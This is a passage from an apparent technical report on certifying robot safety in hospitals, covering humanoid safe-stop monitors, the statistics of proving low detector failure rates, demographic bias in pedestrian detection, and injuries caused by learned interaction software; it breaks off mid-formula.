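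Ding and colleagues give a worst case of about 1.1 seconds, which matches the sum of the longest times when the radio link works normally. If a message takes the full 192 milliseconds, the total is nearly 1.3 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers about 1.8 metres in 1.1 seconds and 2.0 metres in the longer time. Both distances exceed the shorter side of the cell, and the robot may also be walking towards the curtain. The team therefore restricts the robot's speed and the positions it walks to.

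Researchers tested the robot's response to a lost connection by interrupting communication in four ways, such as switching off the radio access point, three times each. The robot reached a stable stand in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. These twelve trials show that the mechanism works, but they are far too few to establish a failure rate.

The robot's own response to the stop command prevents certification. In the Siemens reference design for an ordinary emergency stop, two monitored switches cut power to the motors. They contribute 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, which brings the complete function to 7.35 × 10⁻⁹, within the range for PL e. The humanoid has no such switches because cutting its power would make it fall. Instead, an ordinary onboard computer receives the command and passes it to the manufacturer's balance software. A safety-rated computer could receive the command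 reliably enough for that step to be certified, but nobody has established a failure rate for the balance software or shown how many of its faults the robot would detect.

A walking robot comes to rest only if it puts a foot in the right place. In the simplest model, that place is ahead of its centre of mass by

x = v × √(h/g)

Here v is the walking speed, h is the height of the centre of mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. If h is 0.7 metres, the foot has to land 0.27 metres ahead at 1 metre per second, 0.53 at 2 and 0.80 at 3. A robot that can't reach that far in one step needs several steps to stop. If the command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot has to finish the step before it can stand still, so the stopping time depends on when someone interrupts the beam. Stopping too abruptly can topple it. After stopping, it has to keep balancing,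 whereas the supply robot stays where it is even with a flat battery.

### What remains of the division between rules and learning

A fixed rule can still decide when a humanoid must stop, since the light curtain and the safety controller work as they would on any other machine. But the rule can't carry out the stop, which takes balance software that developers often train instead of writing by hand. In a Simplex design, a wheeled robot's backup controller only has to apply the brakes, while a humanoid's is complex and may itself be learned. Using fixed rules to detect people and learning only to understand them may therefore not keep learning out of the safety function.

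Legged robots are hard to stop safely mainly because they have to balance, rather than because their controllers are learned. Hand-written balance controllers can also fail if a sensor fails, a motor is overloaded or the robot is pushed hard. An assessor could read a hand-written controller line by line, but would still have no failure rate for the whole stop. No standard yet covers this kind of stop, although one for humanoids is in preparation.

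### Predicting whether a stop will succeed

Some researchers want to add a learned monitor that estimates, moment by moment, whether the robot could still stop safely. If the estimate gets too low, the robot stops before it reaches a position from which it can't. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, define the quantity to be estimated as

V(x) = P(the robot reaches a stable stand in time, without falling or hitting anything | it begins to stop in state x)

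The team recorded a G1 robot picking up an object, carrying it and putting it down. They then loaded the recorded states into a simulator, triggered a stop from each and noted whether it succeeded. They used the results to train a neural network to predict whether a stop would succeed. Because most states are easy to predict, the team repeatedly identified the kinds of states the network got wrong and collected more examples of them. This gave nearly the same accuracy as uniform sampling with about 40 per cent less data.

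On five new runs of the real robot, the monitor recognised 94.1 per cent of the unsafe states and raised false alarms in 30.0 per cent of the safe ones. The team had labelled the states by simulating the stop, so these figures measure agreement with a simulator rather than with what would have happened to the robot. Falls made up less than half of the simulated failures. Typically the robot kept its feet still but hit something with its upper body while moving its arms into the stopping posture.

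Floor grip also affects the monitor, whose recognition of unsafe states fell from 88.8 to 74.7 per cent when the simulated floor was less slippery. Sun and colleagues explain that the feet no longer slip slightly during a sudden stop, so the robot tips over the edge of its feet. The same could happen when a robot walks from polished flooring onto a rubber mat.

The paper argues that a monitor that recognises more than 99 per cent of unsafe states satisfies SIL 2. One setting reached 99.4 per cent in simulation, but it also rejected 38 per cent of the safe states. The comparison with SIL 2 is doubtful as well. For a function that works continuously, SIL 2 requires fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours, and converting a percentage of recognised states into such a rate requires knowing how often the unsafe states occur. Three of the paper's authors later co-wrote the Siemens study,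 which takes the more cautious view that such a monitor can reduce the risk but does not by itself supply the evidence needed for certification.

Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, trained both the stopping behaviour and the monitor. In simulation, the stop succeeded from 96.4 per cent of 179,650 poses and movements, which were taken from recordings of people and differed from anything in training. At speeds below 2 metres per second, the success rate stayed above 94 per cent, but it dropped between 2 and 3 metres per second.

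The monitor estimates the probability that the stop will succeed and how close the robot is to falling. The robot attempts the stop only if both estimates have been favourable for the last five control steps, a tenth of a second. Otherwise it goes into a damped fall, in which its joints resist movement but no longer hold it up. In a test on familiar kinds of movement, the monitor wrongly approved 31 of the 797 stops that failed (3.9 per cent). On the unfamiliar movements, a version that also required the two estimates to agree approved 18.5 per cent of the stops that failed.

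The monitor also rejected 1,491 of the 15,364 stops that would have succeeded. A robot that always tried to stop would have fallen 797 times in this test, while one using the monitor would have fallen 2,288 times, with nearly all of those falls damped. Using the monitor is worthwhile only if a damped fall does less than about a third as much harm as a failed stop, and the paper does not measure either harm.

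The team also ran 150 trials on a real G1, triggering the stop near the riskiest moment of each of five movements. The robot failed in 28 of 30 trials of the hardest movement and in 5 of 90 trials of the three easiest. But the researchers had not recorded the robot's posture and inferred the falls from the monitor's own output, so the trials are weak evidence that the monitor is right.

### What the alternatives cost

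Defenders of fixed rules can answer most of these objections without machine learning, by adding sensors, slowing the robot down, keeping people away from it, or making it too light and soft to hurt anyone.

Each added sensor increases the chance of a failure. If a designer surrounds the robot with six of Sonair's ultrasonic sensors and counts them as one safety function, their undetected dangerous failures add up to 9 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which leaves a tenth of the PL d limit for the controller and the brakes. Adding sensors also causes more false stops.

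Lower speed shortens every stopping distance and gives a humanoid a better chance of keeping its balance. Ding and colleagues recommend limiting a humanoid's walking speed to what its balance software can recover from. But slower robots take longer to do their work, so a hospital that halves the speed of its supply robots needs nearly twice as many for the same deliveries. Slow walking also doesn't remove the danger of a fall, since a humanoid can lose its balance while standing still.

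Restricting the area is the most dependable of these measures. In the Siemens cell, the G1 works behind a conveyor and a light curtain, much like the industrial robots it might replace. A hospital could reserve a basement corridor for robots at night, but robots restricted to that corridor couldn't bring patients their medicines.

A soft bumper works well only at low speed. If the robot reacts to a touch within 0.05 seconds and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, the bumper must compress by about 4 centimetres at 0.3 metres per second, but by 30 centimetres at 1.0. A lighter robot releases proportionally less energy when it falls. If its centre of mass drops 0.6 metres, a 35-kilogram humanoid releases about 200 joules and a 10-kilogram one about 60, but the lighter robot could hardly carry a full load of linen.

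A hospital can also avoid the balance problem by choosing a robot that stays upright when its power fails because it has wheels and a low centre of mass. Such a robot can't climb stairs, but it can use the lifts the hospital already has for beds.

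## Whether a low enough error rate can be shown

A robot that drives under linen trolleys has to distinguish a child from a trolley leg, even if it can stop safely. If a learned detector makes that distinction, the hospital needs to know how often it misses someone. The direct way to find out is to run the detector among people and count its failures. The statistics are simple, but showing that the error rate is low enough for a safety function takes more testing than most developers can do. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether other evidence can replace some of that testing.

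### How many hours without a failure

Suppose a detector fails dangerously at a constant average rate of λ times an hour, and each failure is independent of the others. The probability that it gets through n hours without a failure is

P(no failure in n hours) = e^(−λn)

A detector with a dangerous failure rate λ of 3/n per hour has a chance of e⁻³, or about 5 per cent, of running for n hours without a dangerous failure, and a higher rate would make that chance smaller. After n hours without such a failure, the hospital can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

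The table again assumes that the supply robot would hit someone 20 times an hour if it did not stop. The hospital group runs 100 robots, each for 5,000 hours a year.

| Limit to be shown | Hours without a failure | Encounters without a failure | Time needed by 100 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| One failure in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 600,000 | 22 days |
| One failure in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 6 million | 7 months |
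| One failure in 1 million hours | 3 million | 60 million | 6 years |
| One failure in 10 million hours | 30 million | 600 million | 60 years |

If the detector fails once during the test, the hospital would need about 4.7 million hours instead of 3 million to show a limit of one failure in a million hours. The detector's true failure rate also has to be well below the limit for it to have a good chance of passing. At half the limit, it has a 22 per cent chance of completing the 3 million hours without a failure. At a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74 per cent.

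One failure in a million hours is also the threshold for performance level d (PL d), but performance levels describe hardware failures, so the comparison is only an analogy. Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, explains why it still makes sense to give software a failure rate. A program handles any particular input either correctly or incorrectly, but the inputs arrive unpredictably, so errors occur at random times. The rate therefore depends on both the detector and the hospital, and six years without a failure on adult wards would not establish a rate for a children's ward.

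Butler and Finelli wrote about aircraft computers, which were typically required to have a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour flight. They calculated that a tester running one copy would wait more than a million years on average for the first failure, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They concluded that nobody could establish such reliability by testing. Their conclusion does not apply directly to the supply robot, whose limit is far less strict and falls in the range they call moderate reliability. A manufacturer with 2,000 robots in service could collect 3 million hours in under four months.

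The detector could collect those hours without controlling anything, while a certified scanner protects people, but someone would still have to identify its errors. Butler and Finelli note that checking a program's answers often takes much longer than producing them. At five seconds per encounter, checking 60 million encounters would take one person about 50 years of full-time work. Software could do most of the checking by comparing the detector with other sensors, but it would overlook anyone they all missed.

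### Starting from what is already known

Testing could be shorter if engineers had good reasons to trust the detector beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, examined this with Bayesian statistics, which combine a prior belief with new evidence. For an observer who starts out knowing nothing, the probability that a program will run for another t hours without failing, after t₀ hours without a failure, is

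P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 3 million hours without failure, the chance of completing another million is three in four, and the chance of completing another 3 million is one in two. An observer who wants even odds of a million hours without failure, but will test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe before testing that the system can run for a million.

A developer's record seldom justifies such a belief. If a method has produced n successful products in a row, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that the next will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successful detectors would give 90 per cent confidence in the ninth, if it resembles the others. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) describes a more careful method, conservative Bayesian inference, which uses only the prior knowledge that evidence supports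 and draws the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with it. This can somewhat reduce the testing needed.

### The effect of a separate safety layer

A separate safety layer changes the sum much more. If it stops the robot for most of the people whom the learned detector misses, a dangerous failure occurs only when both miss the same person. Suppose the layer misses one dangerous event in 10,000 and its misses are independent of the detector's. The combined rate is then

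one failure in 100 hours × one miss in 10,000 = one failure in 1 million hours

The learned detector may now fail once in 100 hours, or once in 2,000 encounters. The hospital can support that figure with 300 hours of testing, which five robots running day and night would complete in two and a half days.

Engineers still have to show that the safety layer misses no more than one event in 10,000. By the rule of three, that takes 30,000 independent events without a miss. They can stage those events in a laboratory, and they know fairly well which objects are hardest for a laser scanner to detect. This makes the error rate much easier to support for a laser scanner than for a neural network.

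### When both layers fail for the same reason

The calculation assumes that the two layers fail independently, but they can easily share a cause of failure. Low sun along a corridor may dazzle the camera and interfere with the laser scanner. If both layers use the same lidar, dirt on its window affects both. A collapsed patient may be in a posture missing from the training data and also lie below the scanner's beam. The table shows what happens if the safety layer fails in some share of the detector's failures and misses one in 10,000 of the rest.

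| Share of the detector's failures that also defeat the safety layer | Combined failures |
|---|---|
| None | One in 1 million hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | One in 500,000 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | One in 91,000 hours |
| 1 in 100 | One in 9,900 hours |
| 1 in 10 | One in 1,000 hours |

If one in 100 detector failures has a cause that also makes the safety layer fail, the robot is about 100 times more dangerous than calculated. To rule this out by observation, the hospital would have to see the detector fail 30,000 times without the safety layer failing too. At one detector failure per 100 hours, that would take 3 million hours, the same time needed to test the whole robot without assuming that the two fail independently.

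Butler and Finelli made the same argument about aircraft programs that several teams write separately so that one can cover for another. In one example, each program fails once in 10,000 hours, and two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and an engineer who took this as proof that the programs fail independently would calculate a failure rate more than 300 times too low. They also cite an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

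Littlewood and Strigini explain why this can happen even when the teams have nothing in common. Some inputs are harder than others, so a failure by one program suggests that the input is hard and that the next program will probably fail too. The same can happen with two detectors in a hospital. Suppose one person in 100 is hard to detect, for instance because she is wearing dark clothes in dim light, and each detector misses a tenth of such people but nobody else. Each then misses one person in 1,000 overall. If their failures were independent, both would miss the same person once in a million encounters. In fact they do so once in 10,000, because

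0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

A designer can reduce the overlap by choosing layers that work differently. In the University of York's *Zen and the art of safety assurance for machine learning* (2018), Simon Burton, then at Bosch, recommends combining different sensors, such as radar and cameras, with both learned and conventional software. He adds that engineers have to understand the limits of each path in depth. If the supply robot already has a camera, adding an ultrasonic sensor would be better than adding a second camera, since low sun does not affect sound.

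The hospital can also test for overlap directly by recreating every scene in which the learned detector missed someone and placing the safety layer in front of it. If the layer detects the person in all of 300 recreated scenes, it probably misses the person in less than 1 per cent of such scenes. That supports a combined rate of one failure in 10,000 hours, which is a hundred times worse than the rate calculated by assuming that the two systems fail independently. The test is most useful for finding a large overlap early, while the designer can still change a sensor.

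### Counting images instead of encounters

Developers can make a small test look like a large one by counting images instead of encounters. At ten images a second, a camera records 30,000 images in 50 minutes. If the images were independent and the detector made no mistakes, they would support a claim that the miss rate is below one in 10,000. But the robot has only about 17 encounters in that time, and 17 successes only support a claim that the miss rate is below about one in six.

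Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, measured how much it matters whether lidar frames are treated as independent. Using recordings from two public collections, KITTI and nuScenes, they tested whether a lidar-based car detector that kept its wrong reports within a limit under one condition, such as clear weather, also did so under another, such as rain. Of 240 comparisons, 168 gave a definite answer when they treated every frame as independent, but only five did when they counted each continuous recording once.

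Even for modest limits on the error rate, there was far too little independent data. Choosing a setting that keeps wrong reports below 1 per cent would have required at least 299 separate recordings without an error, but the nuScenes validation set has 150 and the KITTI set 45. These are among the best-known collections in the field, so a developer who cites thousands of labelled frames from them may have very little evidence of a low error rate.

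Successive images are not perfect copies, however. Burton describes a network that rates an object as 83 per cent likely to be a pedestrian in one video frame and 26 per cent in the next, although the two frames look the same to a person. Checking several images therefore helps a robot, but nobody can calculate the benefit from the number of images alone. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* counts a sign as detected only if the detector finds it in enough of a series of images. If a detector misses a person in 5 per cent of images and the misses are independent, requiring at least two detections in five images means it misses about one person in 33,000, compared with one in 3.2 million if a single detection is enough. Neither figure is reliable if the misses are dependent.

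### Rare cases and the share of risk

Even a test on a large sample of real encounters can fail to reveal most of the danger. Suppose the detector misses one in 10 million people in ordinary situations but one in 100 in an unusual situation that occurs once in 1,000 encounters. The unusual situation then accounts for 99 per cent of all missed people. A test of 10,000 encounters would include about ten such cases, and the detector would have a 90 per cent chance of missing no one.

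This problem is familiar in conventional software too. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from several large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. They also describe a command and control system that needed nearly 12 times as much testing to make the average time between failures 3.6 times longer, because testers had already found the faults that caused failures most often.

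Engineers can test efficiently by staging the unusual cases and weighting the results by how often each occurs. If the share of situation g is π_g and its miss rate is p_g, the overall miss rate is

p = Σ π_g × p_g

If an unusual case makes up one encounter in 1,000, missing it once in every 20,000 times is enough to reach the overall limit of one miss in 20 million encounters. Supporting that miss rate takes 60,000 staged encounters with that case, instead of 60 million ordinary ones. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that existing test cases often don't follow the distribution a system will meet in use, and that labelling them more precisely is easier than collecting new representative data.

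The method has two serious weaknesses. It leaves out any situation the engineers failed to list. It also allows a high risk for rare groups, because each group contributes little to the average. If wheelchair users were the group in this example, the hospital could meet its overall limit even if the robot missed them at 1,000 times that rate.

### Whom detectors miss more often

Requiring the same error limit for every group is fairer but takes much more evidence. If one encounter in 200 is with a wheelchair user, the hospital's 100 robots would need 1,200 years of ordinary operation to show that they miss no more than one wheelchair user in 20 million. Existing tests are far too small to show this, but they do show that detectors perform differently on different people.

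*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on street images of 194,909 pedestrians in 31 European cities. A detector gives each detection a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the software discards those that score below a threshold chosen by the designer. The table shows the share of pedestrians that four of the detectors missed at different thresholds.

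| Detector | No minimum confidence | At least 0.25 | At least 0.5 | At least 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 1.2% | 5.6% | 8.1% | 10.8% |
| ALFNet | 7.2% | 34.1% | 43.9% | 60.6% |
| CSP | 12.6% | 25.1% | 35.8% | 52.2% |
| MGAN | 15.1% | 41.9% | 44.4% | 47.0% |

The miss rates in the first column are the lowest because even the least confident guesses count as detections, but a robot that stopped for every guess would hardly move. A miss rate therefore means little without the confidence level. The figures also apply to single images, many of them of distant people, so they are not the rates at which a vehicle would hit someone.

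Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that detectors more often missed people who had their legs together, had straight arms or were seen from the side. A person crossing a robot's path usually appears in side view. Hiding the lower body raised the miss rate more than hiding the head. For the best detector, at a confidence level of 0.5, a hidden right knee raised the miss rate by 9.6 percentage points, to roughly three times the rate for people whose knee was visible. The study used street images, but a blanket over a patient's legs might have a similar effect.

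The differences by age are smaller, but a hospital that has established a limit on a detector's error rate for adults can't assume that the limit holds for children. Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite earlier work in which detectors missed children 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as adults. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023), which tested eight detectors on four datasets, also found a significant bias against children.

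The evidence on skin colour is mixed. *Bias Behind the Wheel* found balanced results overall, but Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite a study in which precision was 2.8 per cent lower for people with darker skin in poor light. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, so this figure does not measure how many people were missed. *WIDER-FAIR* (2026) summarises studies of face detection in which people with dark skin were consistently at a disadvantage. A detector that looks for whole bodies may do better than one that looks for faces, and an average over day and night can hide a difference that appears only at night. *Bias Behind the Wheel* also found significant differences between the sexes at night. Because the supply robot works night shifts, its developers should measure the detector's performance for each group under night lighting.

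*Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* (2026) notes that wheelchair users are hard to represent because their equipment varies so much. Its test set has 467 photographs in 192 capture groups. The study measures how well models recognise wheelchair types, not how often they miss people. But even if a detector found the person in all 192 groups, that would only support a claim that its miss rate is below about 1.6 per cent.

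Confusing one mobility aid with another can be harmless or dangerous, depending on what the robot does next. *DROW* (2016) reports that its learned detector for laser data performed well on wheelchairs but less well on walking frames, which were less common in the training data. Much of the weakness came from the network confusing the two. This would not matter if the robot only had to stop, because it should stop for both, but a robot planning a path around the person might leave too little room for a wheelchair.

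### What retraining does to old evidence

When a hospital discovers that its detector misses children, the developer will retrain it with more pictures of children. The new version will probably be better, but the hours of operation recorded with the old version don't prove the new one's failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about repairs to ordinary software. A repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how dangerous that fault may be. An engineer can regain confidence only by running the changed program for a long time.

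Suppose the developer retrains the detector every three months. The 100 robots together run for 125,000 hours with each version, enough to support a limit of one failure in about 42,000 hours. However long the programme runs, the fleet can never support a limit of one in a million hours. Improving the detector often therefore makes it harder to prove that it is safe.

Stored recordings reduce the problem, since the developer can run each new version on all the old encounters within days. But once the developer uses the results to choose between versions, the recordings are no longer an independent test. They also contain only the camera's views from the old robot's path. A small, well-understood change deserves more trust than a new network, but Littlewood and Strigini note that engineers have no accepted measure of how similar two programs are.

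### Simulated encounters

If each encounter lasts ten seconds, 1,000 computers running in parallel can simulate 60 million of them in a week. The results are evidence of the failure rate in the simulated hospital. They apply to the real hospital only if the simulated people, lighting and sensors cause errors as often as the real ones do. Checking this for very rare errors requires the real-world data that the simulator was meant to replace.

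In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) reviewed ways to reduce road testing of assisted and automated vehicles. Several looked promising, but all had missing steps or other substantial shortcomings, and none could fully replace driving in the field. Simulation is more convincing when it finds failures than when it finds none. If a simulated patient under a blue blanket goes undetected, the hospital can check the failure by repeating the case with a real blanket and camera.

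### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets a threshold with a known error rate for any detector. Suppose a hospital records 999 encounters, notes the detector's highest confidence in each, and sets the threshold at the tenth lowest of these values. If the next person comes from the same population, her value is equally likely to fall in any of the 1,000 positions among the others, so the chance that it falls below the threshold is at most 1 per cent.

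This guarantee doesn't depend on how the network works, but it needs nearly as much data as ordinary testing. For a limit of ε, the hospital needs at least 1/ε − 1 encounters, which is about 20 million for a limit of one miss in 20 million. With fewer encounters, the guarantee holds only if the threshold is set so that the robot stops all the time.

The guarantee also holds only on average, so a detector can meet it while missing far more children than adults. It requires the recorded and future encounters to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. New lighting or a different mix of patients breaks this assumption.

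Narteni, Carlevaro and colleagues, in *Ensuring Safe Social Navigation via Explainable Probabilistic and Conformal Safety Regions*, applied the idea to simulated robots crossing one another's paths. They looked for settings of the robots' behaviour that avoid collisions, with a guaranteed limit on the probability that a setting lies in the approved region and still leads to a collision. A related method in the same paper, which holds with a chosen confidence 1 − δ, requires

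number of examples ≥ (7.47/ε) × ln(1/δ)

Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 1 per cent takes about 2,240 examples, which is easy in simulation. Showing that it is below one in a million, at the same confidence, takes more than 22 million.

Patel and Jung tested a related method, which also sets a threshold with a statistical guarantee, under changing conditions. In one comparison, they chose the threshold in clear weather so that on average no more than 10 per cent of the accepted reports in a frame would be wrong. In rain, the share rose from 9 to 17 per cent. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the result treats frames as independent. The direction of the change is still a warning, because a common measure of how well the system separates right from wrong reports did not get worse in the rain, so an engineer who watched only that measure would have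 missed the problem.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Other methods try to detect when an image is unlike anything in the training data. One compares the network's internal values with those from training images. Another runs several separately trained networks and treats disagreement between them as a warning. Patel and Jung used four networks and measured how much their boxes around a car overlapped and their confidence that a car was there. With a threshold strict enough to keep wrong reports below 1 per cent after a change of conditions, the system retained at most 29 per cent of the correct reports. Their combination rule also discarded any car that the first network had missed, even if the other three had found it.

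When a report of a person is uncertain, the supply robot should slow down and keep the report on its map. The designer could make the robot stop whenever any of the four networks reports a person, which would reduce missed detections but increase false alarms. If even one image in 1,000 triggered a false alarm, the robot would stop every 100 seconds on average.

None of these warnings is guaranteed to work in general, because nobody can test a monitor on every unfamiliar thing a hospital may contain. Networks trained on the same pictures may all miss the same person in a corridor, which leaves no disagreement to measure. Burton suggests also checking that a pedestrian detected in the middle of one image does not vanish from the next, milliseconds later. This check does not depend on the network's confidence, but it only catches people the detector found and then lost, not those it never found.

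### Mathematical proofs about networks

Neural-network verification replaces sampling with proof over a whole range of inputs. Take a single artificial neuron that calculates a score from two brightness values, a and b:

score = 2a − b + 0.5

The network reports a person if the score is above zero. For an image with a = 0.5 and b = 0.8, the score is 2 × 0.5 − 0.8 + 0.5 = 0.7. If each value may vary by 0.1 in either direction, the lowest possible score is 2 × 0.4 − 0.9 + 0.5 = 0.4. This is still above zero, so one calculation proves that the network reports a person for all of the infinitely many images in that range.

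In a larger network, the software carries such ranges through each layer, and they become too wide. If two neurons both output a, their difference is always zero, but a program that tracks only the ranges must allow for any value from −0.2 to 0.2. More exact methods avoid this, but the computation they need grows rapidly with the size of the network.

A proof of this kind also shows only that the network's answer stays the same, not that it is right. If the network misses a patient under a blanket, a successful proof may show that it will still miss her in slightly different light. Littlewood and Strigini similarly objected that proofs about ordinary software apply to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, not to the product in the real world. Nobody has a formal description of every camera image that contains a person.

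Verification is more promising for small networks with a few numerical inputs. If such a network recommended the supply robot's speed from ten measurements, engineers could try to prove that the recommended speed never exceeds the limit for any measurements in the permitted range. But a line of ordinary code that caps the speed at the limit would give the same assurance without that proof.

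## How learned interaction can cause physical harm

A hospital doesn't have to prove a low error rate for a learned component whose errors can't injure anyone. Designers often put interaction software, which handles speech, gestures, handovers and other dealings with people, in this category. At worst, the speech software sends the supply robot to the wrong ward, and the robot still keeps a safe distance from everyone on the way. A verified safety layer controls whether the wheels can turn, and nothing anyone says to the robot can shorten its protective zone or raise its speed limit. The hospital could therefore replace the language model every few months without repeating the braking tests.

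This argument is sound for the injuries the safety layer was designed to prevent, nearly all of which are collisions between the robot and a person. A robot can also injure people through the things it carries or pulls, the instructions it gives them, and the contact its task requires.

### Injuries without a forbidden collision

*Does A Loss Of Social Credibility Impact Robot Safety?*, a 2019 position paper by Menon and Holthaus, distinguishes physical hazards, such as the robot's weight crushing someone, from functional hazards, where the robot does its job wrongly or not at all. Its example is Care-O-bot 4, which has safety scanners that can cut the power to its joints, two emergency buttons and a wireless stop. But the robot has no sensors at the arm joint to prevent crushing, so someone has to watch it constantly whenever it uses its arms near people. The arms can also carry hot drinks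 on a tray, and a fault could leave an arm stuck at an angle that tips the drinks onto the user.

If speech software misrecognises "stop", the robot can injure someone who is not near its front. Suppose a patient's drip line catches on the supply robot as it passes her bed. She says "stop", the software transcribes it as "shop", and the robot drives on because its protective zone is empty. If the line has half a metre of slack and the robot is moving at 1.0 metre per second, the line pulls tight after half a second. Even if the software recognised the word correctly, it might take longer than that to do so.

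Speech would also be too unreliable as the only way to stop the robot. If people need to stop it by voice once in 1,000 hours, and the software misses one such command in 50, the stop fails once in 50,000 hours. Hardware that failed that often would meet only performance level a, the weakest grade.

A robot that hands a patient a cup of soup has to detect when she is holding it. If a learned component wrongly classifies the camera image as showing her fingers closed around the cup, the robot lets go and the soup spills in her lap. A simple check with a force sensor in the gripper can help prevent this. A full cup weighing 0.4 kilograms pulls down with about 3.9 newtons, and the gripper could stay closed until she supports at least 3 newtons of that. But the sensor would give the same reading if the cup were resting on the edge of her bed table. Always putting the cup down on the table would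 be safer, though it would take her longer to drink.

Leading someone can also be dangerous. Suppose a patient recovering from a hip operation holds a rail on the back of the robot, and her comfortable walking speed is 0.4 metres per second. The interaction component sets the robot's speed to 0.9 metres per second, a normal pace for most visitors. If she can stretch her arms by 0.3 metres before the rail pulls her forward, she has 0.6 seconds to let go or speed up. The protective zone doesn't help her because it covers the floor in front of the robot.

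A wrong medication reminder can cause harm even if the robot never moves. Menon and Holthaus point out that users can define some of a care robot's behaviour, so its designers can't know every safety-critical function before delivery. An inexperienced user might set a reminder for the wrong times. A learned component can also misinterpret what a patient says. If she says "I haven't had my tablets" and the software misses the negative, the robot records the dose as taken and doesn't remind her again. If it instead records a taken dose as missed, another reminder could lead her to take the dose twice. Ordinary software can prevent a second reminder within the prescribed interval, but it can't verify that she swallowed the first tablet.

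### When people stop heeding the robot

Many care robots reduce a danger only if somebody responds to their warnings. A robot may detect that the oven is on, but the user has to switch it off. Menon and Holthaus explain that designers often intend this, because they want the robot to help people do things for themselves. The robot's safety performance then depends partly on whether people act on its warnings.

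A robot's social credibility is how well it follows the social norms of its surroundings. It can lose credibility by interrupting too often, standing too close or following someone into the bathroom. The user may then ignore it or switch it off. Drivers in one study wanted to be able to turn off an irritating speed warning even though they agreed it was useful. Users may also mistake an unexpected warning for a fault. Airline pilots have tried to debug cockpit automation when it did something they didn't expect, and an untrained user might similarly start trying to fix the robot while the oven stays on.

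Irritation could have a large effect on risk if it leads people to ignore a robot's warnings. Suppose a robot gives 200 justified warnings a year. If people act on 95 per cent of them, they ignore ten. If irritation lowers the figure to 70 per cent, they ignore 60, even though the sensors and loudspeaker work as well as before.

Holthaus, Menon and Amirabdollahian, in *How a Robot's Social Credibility Affects Safety Performance?*, tested the idea with 30 people in a house that the University of Hertfordshire uses for experiments. Each participant worked on Sudoku puzzles while a robot inspected the house and came back with warnings. For half of them, the robot approached from the front and said "Excuse me?" For the others, it passed too close, came up from behind with its head down and said "Hey!" Both groups heard the same warnings, which were about an oven left on, power plugs left on (twice)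 and a second robot that was supposedly overheating.

People tended to respond better to the polite robot, especially at the second warning about the plugs. Some people with the rude robot got up to look but left the device on, and those who switched off the plugs took longer on average than people with the polite robot. Fewer people responded to the second plug warning than to the first, which fits the idea that repeated minor alerts lose their effect.

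None of these differences was statistically significant. With 15 people in each group, even 13 responses against 8 could easily be chance. The paper also reports that the polite robot did better on every item of the two questionnaires about its social qualities, but in the paper's own figures the rude robot scored slightly higher for warmth, 2.79 against 2.70. The setting was also artificial, because the experimenters had told participants that they could choose whether to act, and at least one experimenter stayed in the house. Menon's guidance on robots in social care, *1.2.1 Considering human/machine interactions*, describes the link between credibility and safety as "demonstrated", but this experiment doesn't support so strong a claim. The mechanism is plausible, but nobody can use these results to calculate how many of a rude robot's warnings people would ignore.

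The remedy that Menon and Holthaus propose is easy enough to be worth trying anyway. When the robot's credibility is low, it should put off routine interruptions, such as offering a drink, so that people still listen when it warns them that the oven is on. It can also lower its volume, or approach and wait for the user to speak first. The weakness is that the robot has to estimate its own credibility, probably with a learned component. If that estimate could delay a fire warning, it would become part of a safety function. A fixed list of urgent alerts that the robot always gives immediately would avoid this.

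Too much trust is also dangerous. Menon and Holthaus warn that people who over-trust a robot keep relying on it despite signs that it has failed. A charming robot that gives a patient the wrong reminder may be more dangerous than an irritating one, because the patient is more likely to obey it.

### Dressing and permitted contact

Some tasks make contact hard to avoid. *Provably Safe and Efficient Motion Planning with Uncertain Human Dynamics* (Li, Figueroa and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that pulls a sleeveless jacket onto a person's arm. The size of the armhole keeps the robot's hand close to the arm. A planner that defines safety as avoiding every collision also has to keep the hand away from anywhere the arm might be.

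These two requirements can conflict. Suppose the armhole allows the robot's hand to be at most 8 centimetres from the arm's expected position, but the arm might be up to 10 centimetres from that position. The robot then has no safe place for its hand, so it freezes, as a robot can in a crowd. If better predictions reduce the uncertainty to 6 centimetres, the hand can safely be between 6 and 8 centimetres from the expected position.

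Li and colleagues therefore count a movement as safe if the robot either avoids contact or would make only a gentle impact. They measure the impact by

Ω = (1 + e) × |v_R − v_H| / (1/m_R + 1/m_H)

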